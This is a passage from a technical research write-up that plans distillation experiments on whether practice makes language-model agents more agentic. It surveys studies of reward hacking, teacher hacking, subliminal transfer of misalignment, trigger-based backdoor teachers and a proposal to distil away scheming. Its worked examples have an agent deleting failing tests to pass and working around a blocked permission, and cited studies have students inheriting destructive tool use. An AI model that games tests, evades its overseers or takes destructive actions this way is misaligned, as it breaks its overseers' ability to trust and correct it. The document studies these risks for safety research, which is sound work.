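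*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses the sequence-level objective for students that cannot copy the teacher exactly. It gives an algorithm that learns this objective from trajectories the teacher wrote, with the best possible guarantee. Training can therefore give credit for later agreement with the teacher without practice, although the two usually occur together.

In the date-parsing example, the sequence-level version trains the student to choose the edit that makes the tests pass, although nobody scored the tests. It does so only because the two models' predictions differ after a failure. If they differed after a success instead, the same rule would train the student to avoid succeeding. A student that responds badly to failed tests might also learn not to run them. In each case, training changes an early choice because of its later consequences, which it must do to reward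 planning. The argument in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* that next-token training does not reward planning therefore applies to the token-level version but not to the sequence-level one.

With several teachers, even a student of unlimited capacity would keep this bias. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the student that minimizes sequence-level reverse KL to several teachers. At each token, this student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, multiplied by a term that is larger when the teachers agree more about what follows. Suppose two equally weighted teachers both give *a* and *b* probability 0.5 and agree about everything after *a*. After *b*, one gives the two possible actions 0.9 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The best student then chooses *a* 62.5% of the time. With a single teacher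 the agreement term is always 1, so arm C is easier to interpret if it uses only one teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that token-level distillation can also use attempts that stop midway, because the score for a token does not depend on the tokens after it. An attempt cut off before the tests run has no outcome, but it still trains the student.

### When the teacher's probabilities contain the reward

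Dropping credit for later steps is no protection if the teacher's probabilities already include that credit. The clearest case is a teacher produced by KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes and penalises it for drifting from its starting point. If *q*₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities for whole responses, such training maximises:

- Average reward − β × KL(*q*, *q*₀), where KL(*q*, *q*₀) is the average of log(*q*/*q*₀) over the model's own responses.

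The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A known formula gives the optimum by multiplying each response's starting probability by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's reward, and dividing by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the teacher is exactly this optimum and the student begins from the same starting model. The teacher's log-probability for a response is then log *q*₀ + *r*/β − log *Z*. Putting this into the reverse KL between student and teacher gives:

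- Reverse KL to the teacher = KL(*q*, *q*₀) − average reward/β + log *Z*.

Multiplying by −β turns the right-hand side into the reinforcement-learning objective minus a constant. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. Minimising reverse KL to the teacher is therefore the same problem as maximising the original reward with its penalty.

For example, suppose the starting model leaves the failing tests alone with probability 0.8 and deletes them with probability 0.2. Leaving them earns a reward of 0, and deleting them earns 1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the 0.2 by e², about 7.39. After rescaling, the teacher leaves the tests alone with probability 0.351 and deletes them with probability 0.649.

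When distillation begins, the log-ratio reward is ln(0.351/0.8), about −0.82, for leaving the tests alone and ln(0.649/0.2), about 1.18, for deleting them. These differ by exactly 2, the difference between the original rewards divided by β. Nobody runs the script during distillation, but the student still learns to delete the tests as often as the teacher, which learned to do so from the script's reward.

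The same applies to actions that receive no reward themselves. Suppose that, before this choice, the starting model is equally likely to open the test file or the parser, and that opening the parser always leads to a reward of 0. The optimal teacher opens the test file about 69% of the time, because doing so may lead to the deletion. Token-level distillation trains the student to match this 69% without crediting the student for anything that happens later. The labels already reflect which first step can lead to reward, because the teacher learned this in training.

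Yang and colleagues start from a more general identity, in which the log-ratio reward equals (log *p* − log *m*) − (log *q* − log *m*) for any reference model with probabilities *m*. On-policy distillation is therefore always KL-regularised reinforcement learning with a reward of log(*p*/*m*) and a β of 1. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) and *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) both derive the counterpart for single tokens.

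This identity shows that distillation can be written as reinforcement learning, but an outcome influences the student through the teacher only if the teacher learned from outcomes. The reference can be any model, and the teacher could have learned entirely from human demonstrations. For a teacher trained with reinforcement learning, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) interprets the log-ratio between the teacher and the same model before that training as an implicit reward. The paper's method trains another model on this log-ratio instead of on the teacher's probabilities.

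Yang and colleagues also tested a case close to the one in the proof. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then distilled the trained model back into the original. After 50 steps of distillation, the student's average accuracy on four competition tests rose from 15.4% to 46.5%, compared with 46.0% for the teacher. The student's answers were also about as long as the teacher's.

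They then varied the weight on the log-ratio between the teacher and the starting model. Weights below 1 produced students between those two models in accuracy and length. A weight of 1.25 raised accuracy to 48.0%, while 100 more steps of reinforcement learning brought the teacher only to 46.9%. In the invented example, the same weight would raise the rate of deleting tests from 65% to 75%. A larger weight on the log-ratio acts like more reinforcement learning. With a teacher like this, arm C would already include much of the effect of outcome reward, so the gap between arms C and D would understate that effect.

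Real teachers depart from the proof's assumptions in several ways. Yang and colleagues trained theirs without a KL penalty, so β was zero and the formula does not apply. The optimum would then put all its probability on the highest-reward responses, and the teacher's behavior depends on when training stopped. Their teachers were still improving when it did. A mathematics teacher trained for 1,200 steps instead of 500 reached 51.9%.

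Many teachers are also larger than the student and come from a different starting model, so the log-ratio mixes the effect of reward with differences in knowledge and style. Consistent with this, when Yang and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a smaller student with extra weight on the log-ratio, the student did better if they measured the log-ratio from an earlier version of the teacher rather than of the student.

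With such a teacher, training on the log-ratio can even lower the outcome reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives an example with three actions that earn 1, 0.5 and 0. The student's probabilities for them are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, for an average reward of 0.275. The teacher's are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65, for an average of 0.325. A small reverse-KL step towards the teacher still lowers the student's average reward, mainly because it moves probability away from the action that earns 0.5. If the teacher were the exact optimum for these rewards from the student's starting point, the first step would not lower the regularised objective.

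Even when the optimum is the same, a student that trains for a limited time on limited tasks may not reach it everywhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained a small model on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. They then trained a copy with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps and distilled this teacher into the original model. The student gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of the length used in distillation, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 steps.

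In the same team's experiments with Qwen3-8B, students distilled from reinforcement-learning teachers scored 8.6 points below the starting model on harder mathematics tests, while the teachers themselves scored 11.4 points below it. Outside the training tasks, a distilled student can therefore show smaller gains than its teacher, and also smaller losses. Researchers often measure agentic behaviour on tasks unlike those used in training, so a student might pick up less of that behaviour from its teacher than its scores on the training tasks suggest.

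### Over-optimising the teacher's score

Reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher gives the behaviour a high probability. Even so, the teacher may be a poor guide to the real goal, or it may give high probability to the next token of a text that it would almost never have written.

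Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, tested for the first problem. They needed a known target, so they used a language model with 3 billion parameters as an "oracle" that defined correct behaviour. They first trained a teacher and a student on the oracle's responses, then distilled the teacher into the student on tasks such as summarising and translation. They could then measure the student's distance from the teacher, which training reduces, and its distance from the oracle, which is what matters.

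When the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's responses, it kept getting closer to the teacher but eventually moved away from the oracle. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. It did not occur when either the teacher or the student wrote new responses throughout training, or when training on the fixed set stopped after one to three passes. Teacher hacking was worse with fewer prompts and more responses to each, which suggests that the cause is a lack of variety in the data.

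In these experiments, teacher hacking occurred with offline distillation but not with on-policy distillation. If arm A reuses a small set of demonstrations many times while arm B gets new trajectories at every step, teacher hacking may hurt arm A's results and make practice look more beneficial than it is. Arm A would need new or plentiful teacher trajectories for a fair comparison.

However, training on the student's own text does not always prevent over-optimisation. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, distilled Qwen3-4B into a smaller base model that had no supervised fine-tuning. The training loss fell smoothly, but 99.4% of the student's final responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's figures were 2.1% and zero.

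The cause was visible before training. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by their average log-ratio reward. The highest-ranked responses were longer and more repetitive than the rest, and almost none were correct. A likely explanation is that once a text has repeated itself many times, even a teacher that generates good text predicts another repetition, as the student does. The log-ratio for each further repetition is then close to zero, which is high for a reward that is usually negative.

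Another pair of models in the same study behaved differently. The teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers trained from the student model using reinforcement learning. The log-ratio reward favoured correct and shorter answers, and the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. We would expect this from the equivalence result, since the log-ratio between such a teacher and its own starting model should reflect the reward it learned from.

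The student mostly improved on problems it could already solve occasionally. On three competition tests, Cui and colleagues found no problem that the trained student solved and the starting model could not, given up to 1,024 attempts. In this respect, distillation worked the way they say reinforcement learning does, by making some of the student's existing responses more likely.

In Tiapkin and colleagues' study, the teacher and student had both learned from the oracle beforehand and wrote fairly short texts. The student that collapsed in the other study was an untuned model writing up to 8,192 tokens. These differences may explain why new student text was enough to prevent over-optimisation in the first study but not in the second. Agentic tasks are also long, like the texts in the second study. A student that keeps repeating a failing command could earn a high log-ratio reward, as repetitive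 prose does, without any outcome reward.

### Other ways for outcomes to enter

Outcomes can also influence the student through decisions made outside the loss. The most direct of these is to discard failed attempts, as arm F does with the teacher's. If arm C discarded the student's failed attempts, it would mix distillation with reinforcement learning.

A filter can select for success even when success is not its criterion. Cui and colleagues reduced the collapse by ignoring responses that reached the length limit, which left only about 10% of the responses to train on. In an agentic task, an attempt that reaches the limit has usually failed, so the same filter would favor successful attempts. Starting from a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning also prevented the collapse, without a filter during distillation.

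Test results visible in the transcript need different treatment. In the token-level version, a result affects only the labels for later tokens, so it can teach the student how to respond to a failure but cannot strengthen the earlier choices that led to a success. Learning to respond to such results is part of practice, and hiding them would remove many of the situations that make practice worthwhile. In the sequence-level version, disagreement after a failed test can count against everything that led up to it, as in the configuration file example.

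Some methods give the teacher information that the student lacks. In one *OPD+* experiment, the teacher is the student model with the correct solution added to its prompt. Its labels can then favour steps towards the known answer before the student has produced any result. A teacher with access to the hidden tests would do the same in a coding task. Such a teacher gives no score, but its labels still carry information about which outcomes would count as success. In arms B and C, the teacher should get only the prompt and transcript that the student gets.

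Task outcomes can also affect the final model through the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. *OPD+* reports results from the best checkpoint for each method. Choosing the one of 20 checkpoints that passes the most tests conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about outcomes, whereas pass-or-fail rewards on 10,000 attempts could convey up to 10,000 bits. The choice could still bias the measurements if the checkpoints differ in persistence and the persistent ones score higher. Fixing the number of training steps in advance avoids this. Picking the checkpoint closest to the teacher would also avoid using task scores, but researchers would have to read the outputs as well, because the loss stayed smooth in the run that collapsed.

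The same concern applies to the choice of learning rate, other settings, and the teacher. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose the external teacher with the best test scores in each subject. Some selection is hard to avoid because the teacher needs to be competent. If all the arms share a teacher and use the same rule for choosing settings, selection is less likely to explain a difference between them.

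### Which version is free of outcome reward

Arm B comes closest to being reward-free in the ordinary sense. With forward KL over the full vocabulary, it is supervised learning on labels for states the student reached, as in DAgger, and needs no policy gradient. Arm C has a reward in the technical sense, because its update weights sampled tokens by the log-ratio. In the token-level version, though, nothing that happens after a token affects its weight. "Free of outcome reward" therefore describes both arms more accurately than "reward-free".

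| Version, with no filtering by result | How outcomes can affect the student's training |
|---|---|
| Token-level, teacher never trained on outcomes | Only as observations in the transcript |
| Sequence-level, teacher never trained on outcomes | Also as credit for earlier choices, where outcomes predict later disagreement |
| Token-level, teacher trained on outcomes | Through observations and the teacher's probabilities |
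| Sequence-level, teacher trained on outcomes | Through all of these |

Only the version in the first row can be called reward-free without qualification, and only if the teacher sees no hidden answers and nobody chooses checkpoints by task score. KL direction doesn't affect this, because a perfect copy of an outcome-trained teacher is the same model whichever divergence produced it. The sequence-level version is a poor choice for arm C even with a suitable teacher, because it can reward the student for reaching a successful result. If the teacher has learned from outcomes, the token-level version still removes outcome reward from the student's own training, and comparing arms C and D then measures what direct reward adds to what the student has already acquired from the teacher.

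## Choosing the teacher

In the token-level version, the student gets no credit for results, but its teacher may have learned from them, so the choice of teacher determines what the arm tests. If the teacher was trained on outcomes, the arm tests whether agentic behaviour can pass to a student that never receives a reward; if not, it tests whether practice alone produces the behaviour. Both experiments run the same code on the same tasks, and a student that works around a blocked permission looks the same in either.

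### Crossing lineage with the source of states

A teacher's lineage is its training history, especially whether it included outcome reward. Researchers can cross lineage with the source of states by running arms A and B twice, once with a teacher trained on outcome reward and once with a teacher trained without it. Both arms use forward KL, so the four students differ only in their teacher's lineage and the source of their states.

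| Teacher | Teacher's states (arm A) | Student's states (arm B) |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on outcomes | Copying without reward | Practice without reward |
| Trained on outcomes | Inheritance from demonstrations | Inheritance plus practice |

The baseline is a student that copies an unrewarded teacher's demonstrations. This student may still be more agentic than the starting model, because people who write about fixing software often persist, and a teacher trained on their text may persist too.

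If the student that practises under the same teacher is more agentic than this baseline, practice has an effect of its own. No other cell tests this directly. A null result is weaker evidence, because the teacher may be unable to continue properly from the student's mistakes, which would make its labels useless for training.

With the outcome-trained teacher, a rise in arm A over the baseline would suggest that a student can acquire habits learned through reward from fixed text alone. In arm B the student both practises and inherits the teacher's habits, so a high rate there is hard to interpret without results from the other three cells.

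Suppose the invented rates from the six-arm example, 8% in arm A and 11% in arm B, came from an outcome-trained teacher. Repeating the two arms with an unrewarded teacher could give either of these results:

| Teacher | Arm A | Arm B | Practice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes | 8% | 11% | 3 points |
| Never trained on outcomes, first possibility | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Never trained on outcomes, second possibility | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

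In the first case, practice adds 3 points under either teacher. In the second, practice only helps the student copy an agentic teacher more completely, by supplying labels in states where offline copying is weakest. An experiment with one teacher would show the same 3-point gain in both cases.

The two teachers should start from the same model and reach similar accuracy, but similar accuracy does not ensure that they pass on the same things to a student. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter teacher that had extra reinforcement learning on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, trained with the student's own recipe. Students trained either on problems that both teachers solved or on problems that both failed. The reward-trained teacher improved its students even when they trained on the failed problems, while the other teacher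 was ineffective even with the solved ones. Correct answers to the training problems therefore do not explain what the extra training added.

A difference between the two lineage rows could come from the teacher's practice rather than its reward, because a teacher trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has also practised on its own states. Using the finished student from the "practice without reward" cell as a third teacher would help separate the two, since it has practised but has never learned from a score. This requires only another round of distillation.

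The starting student matters too, because a teacher can remove habits as well as add them. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* started with JustRL-1.5B, a model trained with outcome reward, and used the checkpoint from before that training as its teacher. The student's performance fell almost exactly to its earlier level. A 7-billion-parameter teacher lowered it to about the same level, even though that teacher outscored the student. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports the same regression towards the earlier checkpoint when training used only the opening part of each response. If the student in the experiment already had agentic habits from earlier reinforcement learning, an unrewarded teacher might erase them, and practice would seem to make models less agentic.

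A sensible plan is to use the unrewarded teacher for the main arms and add arms A and B with the outcome-trained teacher. Comparing C with D then measures the effect of outcome reward when none has already entered through the teacher.

### Misaligned teachers and aligned students

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how much of a teacher's misbehaviour passes to a student through harmless text. To make each teacher, they fine-tuned an ordinary chat model on 4,100 harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as bad medical advice. There were twelve kinds, each combining one of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). The student was the same chat model without the harmful tuning. It trained on 240 harmless prompts, with up to five responses to each.

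The study compared supervised fine-tuning, offline distillation with forward KL over the full vocabulary, and on-policy distillation with reverse KL, in which the teacher scored only the sampled tokens. Before the student trained on the teacher's responses, a judge model removed any that it scored as even moderately misaligned or incoherent. All three methods used the same prompts, batch size, number of steps and range of learning rates, and the reported figures come from each method's best run.

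The judge then scored the students' answers to questions from the twelve categories. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for being safe, truthful and helpful but above 50 for coherence. For Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, the rates were:

| Model | After harmless general prompts | After mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Student, supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
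| Student, on-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student, offline distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

*The misaligned teachers averaged 83.3% and the student before training 6.7%.*

The student trained on-policy never saw a word the teacher wrote, and it still gave misaligned answers ten times as often as before. The averages in the table cover only four teachers, those tuned on advice or critique in medicine or sport. Across all twelve, the gap between on-policy and offline distillation disappears:

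| Model | Teacher | Supervised | On-policy | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

These two forms of distillation differ in KL direction, in how many tokens the teacher scores, and in who writes the text. Another of Askin and colleagues' tests comes closer to comparing arms A and B. They kept forward KL over the full vocabulary but replaced the teacher's responses with ones the student had written before training. The misalignment rates were about the same. With teachers tuned on summarising, for example, they were 19.8% on the student's text and 18.6% on the teacher's for Llama, and 20.6% and 20.5% for Qwen. The student wrote its text only once, so the test omits the part of practice in which a student encounters the results of its own changes. The test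 also used responses of at most 256 tokens, which leave little room for errors to compound.

Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation worked only by amplifying the few misaligned answers that the student wrote. They had the judge discard such answers before each update, which removed 15–20% of the samples. The final rates barely changed: 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it for Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo.

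The earlier example of deleting failing tests shows how a filter can fail. The log-ratio reward for leaving the tests alone was about −0.82, because the teacher does so less often than the student. If a filter discards every attempt that includes a deletion, the student trains only on attempts where it left the tests alone. The negative reward makes that choice less likely, so deletion becomes more likely. With the plain policy-gradient update, the filter slows this process, but the student still ends up deleting the tests as often as the teacher does, even though no deletion appeared in its training data.

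Askin and colleagues also separated the effect of the teacher from the effect of the model that wrote the text. They kept the prompts fixed and used offline distillation to pair each of two Qwen3-14B teachers with responses written by each of the same two models. One model had learned to give harmful medical tutoring and the other to write harmful summaries about sport. Students of the tutoring teacher had an average misalignment rate of 52.8% when trained on its own text and 51.7% when trained on the other model's. Students of the summarising teacher averaged 12.8% with the tutoring model's text and 16.4% with its own. The teacher largely determined how often misalignment appeared and on which kinds of question.

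How much of the teacher's behaviour the student picked up depended on the prompts. The 7,500 mathematics problems produced more than six times as many responses as the general prompts but transferred much less of the behaviour, probably because solving an equation leaves little room for bad advice. Similarly, if the training tasks in an experiment on agency never present an obstacle worth working around, an agentic teacher may pass on little of its behaviour, and researchers could wrongly conclude that inheritance is weak.

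Aligned teachers had a stronger effect than misaligned ones. Offline distillation from the original chat model on the harmless prompts cut the misalignment rate of misaligned Llama students from 75.3% to 0.4%. Even distillation on the harmful prompts and answers that had caused the misalignment cut it to 3.3%. All three methods restored students nearly to their original state, whereas misaligned teachers made students only partly misaligned. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference.

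These results cover only misaligned answers, such as recommending a dangerous dose. The students were not tested on tasks that required them to take actions, deal with obstacles and pursue a goal over several steps. The teachers also learned their behaviour from examples of harmful answers, so the experiment does not show whether habits learned through outcome reward transfer as easily.

### Preferences, placebo teachers and controls

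Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied it on-policy with a control that an experiment on agency could borrow. They fine-tuned small language models on synthetic documents that present one animal, such as the bear, as the one people love most. A student then continued the openings of ordinary documents and was trained with reverse KL to match the fine-tuned teacher's probabilities on those continuations. They screened both the prompts and the continuations for animal words.

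Each result had a matched control with a placebo teacher, which was the same base model fine-tuned on synthetic documents that do not mention animals. The placebo teacher's students were trained in the same way. Subtracting their preference removes any effect of distillation that does not depend on the trait. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 teacher–student pairs, including pairs that differed in size or family.

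Part of the signal travelled through the teacher's probabilities for animal words at points where no animal appeared in the text. Tang and colleagues removed 43 spellings of animal names from the loss in a version that trained the student only on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control when teacher and student shared a base model. Almost no transfer remained from a 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student. An agentic teacher could similarly pass on a tendency to retry by giving "retry" slightly more probability in transcripts that contain no retries.

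Two teachers can also show a trait equally strongly but pass on different amounts of it. When the synthetic documents stated the preference at the start instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased, but its students were much less biased. First-person statements strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened its transfer to students. Matching two teachers on measured persistence would therefore not guarantee that they transmit equal amounts of it. Using several teachers of each lineage would be safer than using a single pair.

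Studies disagree about when transfer occurs. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, gave teachers a preference through a prompt and trained students on number sequences the teachers wrote. The prompt acted much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations, and the students learned a similar vector. Blank and colleagues conclude that this explains why subliminal learning does not cross between models, and that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that scales each parameter's updates separately. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer between models and without such an optimiser. Their models were mostly much smaller and had no instruction tuning, which may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, a teacher from another model family does not reliably block inheritance.

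Animal preferences are far simpler than persistence, which depends on what has just happened. Blank and colleagues found that traits poorly captured by a single vector did not transfer subliminally, so complex behavior might not transfer through unrelated tasks. But this limit would not prevent transfer when the training tasks contain obstacles and the teacher labels the student's responses to them, because the student is then imitating how the teacher handles obstacles.

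Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, came closer to agentic behaviour, though with offline training. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to prefer destructive tools, such as ones that delete files or terminate accounts, and had it write 400 plans for tasks that required no destructive action. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched a list of related words, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. In a simulated environment where tool calls took effect over up to eight turns, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the model before fine-tuning.

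Their controls show that some of this was unrelated to destruction. One control teacher learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible tools, and 11.2% of its student's episodes ended in destruction. In a simpler test, where the model only had to write a plan, a student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks chose a destructive action first 16.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% before training. The control teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and their students learned to do the same. Once students could investigate before acting, the control students' rates fell almost to the baseline on this measure, but the rate for the destructive teacher's student did not.

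A distilled student might look more agentic because it copied its teacher's terse, decisive style. A placebo teacher with the same style would reveal this. Variation between training runs can also mislead. Three runs of the same plan-writing experiment gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of that conditional behaviour, which fits the idea that simple dispositions transfer more easily than responses to particular situations. However, the teacher had learned the condition only weakly, which may be the sole reason it did not transfer.

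### Four candidate teachers

| Teacher | Best use | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Larger supervised-only model | Practice without reward | Extra knowledge, and reward hidden in its lineage |
| Reward-trained version of the student | Inheritance | The teacher also practised |
| The student itself, with extra context | A teacher of equal size | The context changes behaviour as well as information |
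| Human | Labels with no machine lineage | Human goals, and labels in a different form |

**A larger supervised-only model** can correct a weak student, but some of its labels depend on things the student cannot know. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with synthetic tasks. Students wrote exactly correct answers more than 95% of the time when the teacher had a new skill, but never passed about 30% when it had new facts, because the teacher was confident about digits that the students could only guess. In the date-parsing task, a larger teacher may remember where a library keeps its settings and edit that file at once. Its labels would push the student to edit without looking first, which could be mistaken for boldness.

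It is harder to find a teacher with no reward training anywhere in its lineage. R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting checkpoint for JustRL-1.5B, learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with outcome reward. The experiments that distilled R1-Distill-1.5B back into JustRL-1.5B therefore compared two levels of reward influence, without a reward-free model.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) notes that the smaller Qwen3 models went through both offline and on-policy distillation from stronger models, and that Gemma 2 also used distillation on the student's own text. A small Qwen3 model can therefore carry the effects of reinforcement learning that its developers applied only to its teachers. Supervised data can also contain a hidden outcome signal if someone kept only the answers that passed a check, and recent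 web text includes the output of reward-trained chatbots.

A teacher trained for the purpose, starting from a base model with published data and using unfiltered human demonstrations, has the clearest record of its training. For some purposes it can be small. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes using a small supervisor trained for honesty as the on-policy teacher of larger students, and Tang and colleagues' smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model they tried, up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, a teacher of agentic tasks has to be competent at them. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also warns that training can fail if the teacher and student are too mismatched.

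Using **the reward-trained version of the student** as the teacher avoids most differences in knowledge and style between the two. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that matching a reward-trained teacher normally transfers three things together: what reinforcement learning changed, what the teacher preferred before it, and the limits imposed by the teacher's size. A teacher and student that start from the same checkpoint share the last two, so they differ mainly in what reinforcement learning changed.

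The student's own checkpoint after reinforcement learning is a good teacher for testing inheritance but a poor one for testing practice alone, since distilling it can amount to optimising the original reward. The checkpoint from before reinforcement learning doesn't work as a placebo teacher. It is identical to the untrained student, so every log-ratio is zero and the student has nothing to learn. A useful placebo has to undergo some other training of similar length.

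For a student that starts from a different checkpoint, the same paper isolates the effect of reward by subtracting the earlier checkpoint's raw token scores from the teacher's. It then uses the difference to rescale updates from the student's own outcome reward. Arm B or C could use the subtraction but not the whole method.

**A self-teacher** is a copy of the student that sees extra information, usually the correct solution, so the teacher and student don't differ in size or model family. To test whether its gains come from knowing the answer, Ichihara and colleagues gave the teacher the worked solution to a different problem, with a note that it was not a hint for the current one.

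| Average accuracy of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5% | 21.0% | 11.8% |
| Teacher sees the correct solution | 45.0% | 32.2% | 16.2% |
| Teacher sees another problem's solution | 55.8% | 42.9% | 25.6% |

*AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.*

The unrelated solution worked better on all three, so the context must have changed the teacher's predictions in some way other than by revealing an answer. Replacing the mathematical examples with physics ones lowered accuracy and made many responses repeat endlessly. In one run with Qwen3-4B, the teacher saw only the problem, as the student did, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. Measuring any effect of privileged information therefore requires controls like these.

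In an experiment on agency, the extra context given to a self-teacher could be advice such as "check the error message before editing", which reveals no outcome. But an instruction to persist would teach the student the behaviour that the researchers want to explain. A self-teacher also shares the student's training history, so it is free of reward training only if the student is.

**A human teacher** who works without a chatbot brings in no hidden influence from other models. There is a precedent in Ross and colleagues' driving experiment, where a person labelled the learner's states. People supply one action for each state, not probabilities over a vocabulary, so arm B would train on sampled labels, and arm A should use human demonstrations in the same form. Each new batch of student trajectories adds to the labelling cost.

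Human teachers also pursue goals, and they learned from success and failure long before the experiment. A student that copies a stubborn programmer may become stubborn without any machine-learning reward. Describing a human teacher as "never trained on outcomes" can therefore only mean that no score shaped the labels through model training. Even that is untrue if the labellers receive bonuses when the student passes its tests.

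### Whether distillation can leave reward hacking behind

The outcome-trained row of the design is also relevant to a safety proposal in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post notes that distilling the results of reinforcement learning back into the original base model takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did. Suppose a developer can make a model capable only by using environments in which it often cheats, and this cheating leads it to scheme against its overseers. The developer could then collect trajectories in which the model uses its skills honestly, remove any in which it still cheats, and train the original base model on the rest. The new model might acquire the skills without the scheming.

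According to the post, cheating is harder to filter out during the original reinforcement learning than from a distillation set. Many useful attempts also contain some cheating, and training against a detector teaches the model to evade detection. A distillation set only has to be clean once. A more speculative hope in the post is that the new model would predict a range of possible agents instead of being one coherent schemer.

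*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some support for filtering. It removed every cheating trajectory from a supervised training set, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The model learned the real task without discovering the exploit for itself, and cheating stayed near zero throughout.

The transfer results are less encouraging. According to the post, the method could fail because subtle cheats escape the filter, or because clean trajectories contain enough information about the original model to reproduce its character. Askin and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both found that traits could pass through filtered text. This may be more likely in Redwood's main case, because the student starts from the teacher's own base model. When Tang and colleagues trained students on number sequences written by a teacher, 97% of runs between copies of the same Pythia model beat every control,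 compared with 19% when the models differed in both initial weights and data order. Using another base model might therefore reduce the risk in offline distillation. In on-policy distillation, they found that transfer was not consistently stronger between matching models.

On-policy distillation also gives the developer less to filter. The proposal relies on choosing which of the teacher's actions the student sees, but an on-policy student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to actions that neither model took.

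The post also suggests training the distilled model to imitate humans or a weaker model that does not scheme, then restoring its abilities with a small amount of reinforcement learning. Askin and colleagues' success with aligned teachers makes the imitation step look feasible, although they were reversing a light fine-tune, not a strategy learned over a long training run. This step would probably also remove useful skills, since JustRL-1.5B lost the skills it had gained from reinforcement learning when it was trained to imitate an earlier model. Redwood acknowledges that the final round of reinforcement learning could bring the scheming back.

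A direct test would need two reward-trained teachers, one of which learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes two suitable training environments. One has 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model can pass by exiting before they run or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The other blocks these exploits, and models trained in it do not cheat. Researchers could distil each kind of model into copies of the same base model, both offline and on-policy, using only honest attempts at ordinary problems. Both teachers would have learned from outcomes, so extra cheating among the cheating teacher's students would point to inherited reward hacking rather than to outcome training in general.

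Either result would be useful. As Redwood Research notes in another post, a student that inherits misalignment may be easier to catch than its teacher, and one that does not may be a safe replacement. For the experiment on agency, inheritance would mean that researchers could learn little about practice from an agentic student of an outcome-trained teacher, however carefully they filtered its trajectories.

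## Training the arm and checking that it worked

Once the researchers have a teacher, they can train the student. If the student is no more agentic after training, practice may have no effect on agency, or the training may have failed to teach the student anything. A test of agency would give the same result in both cases, so the researchers also need to check separately whether the student learned from the training.

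### The training loop

The following loop trains arm B or arm C of the six-arm design, using the token-level version:

```
student = copy of the starting checkpoint     # the same for every arm
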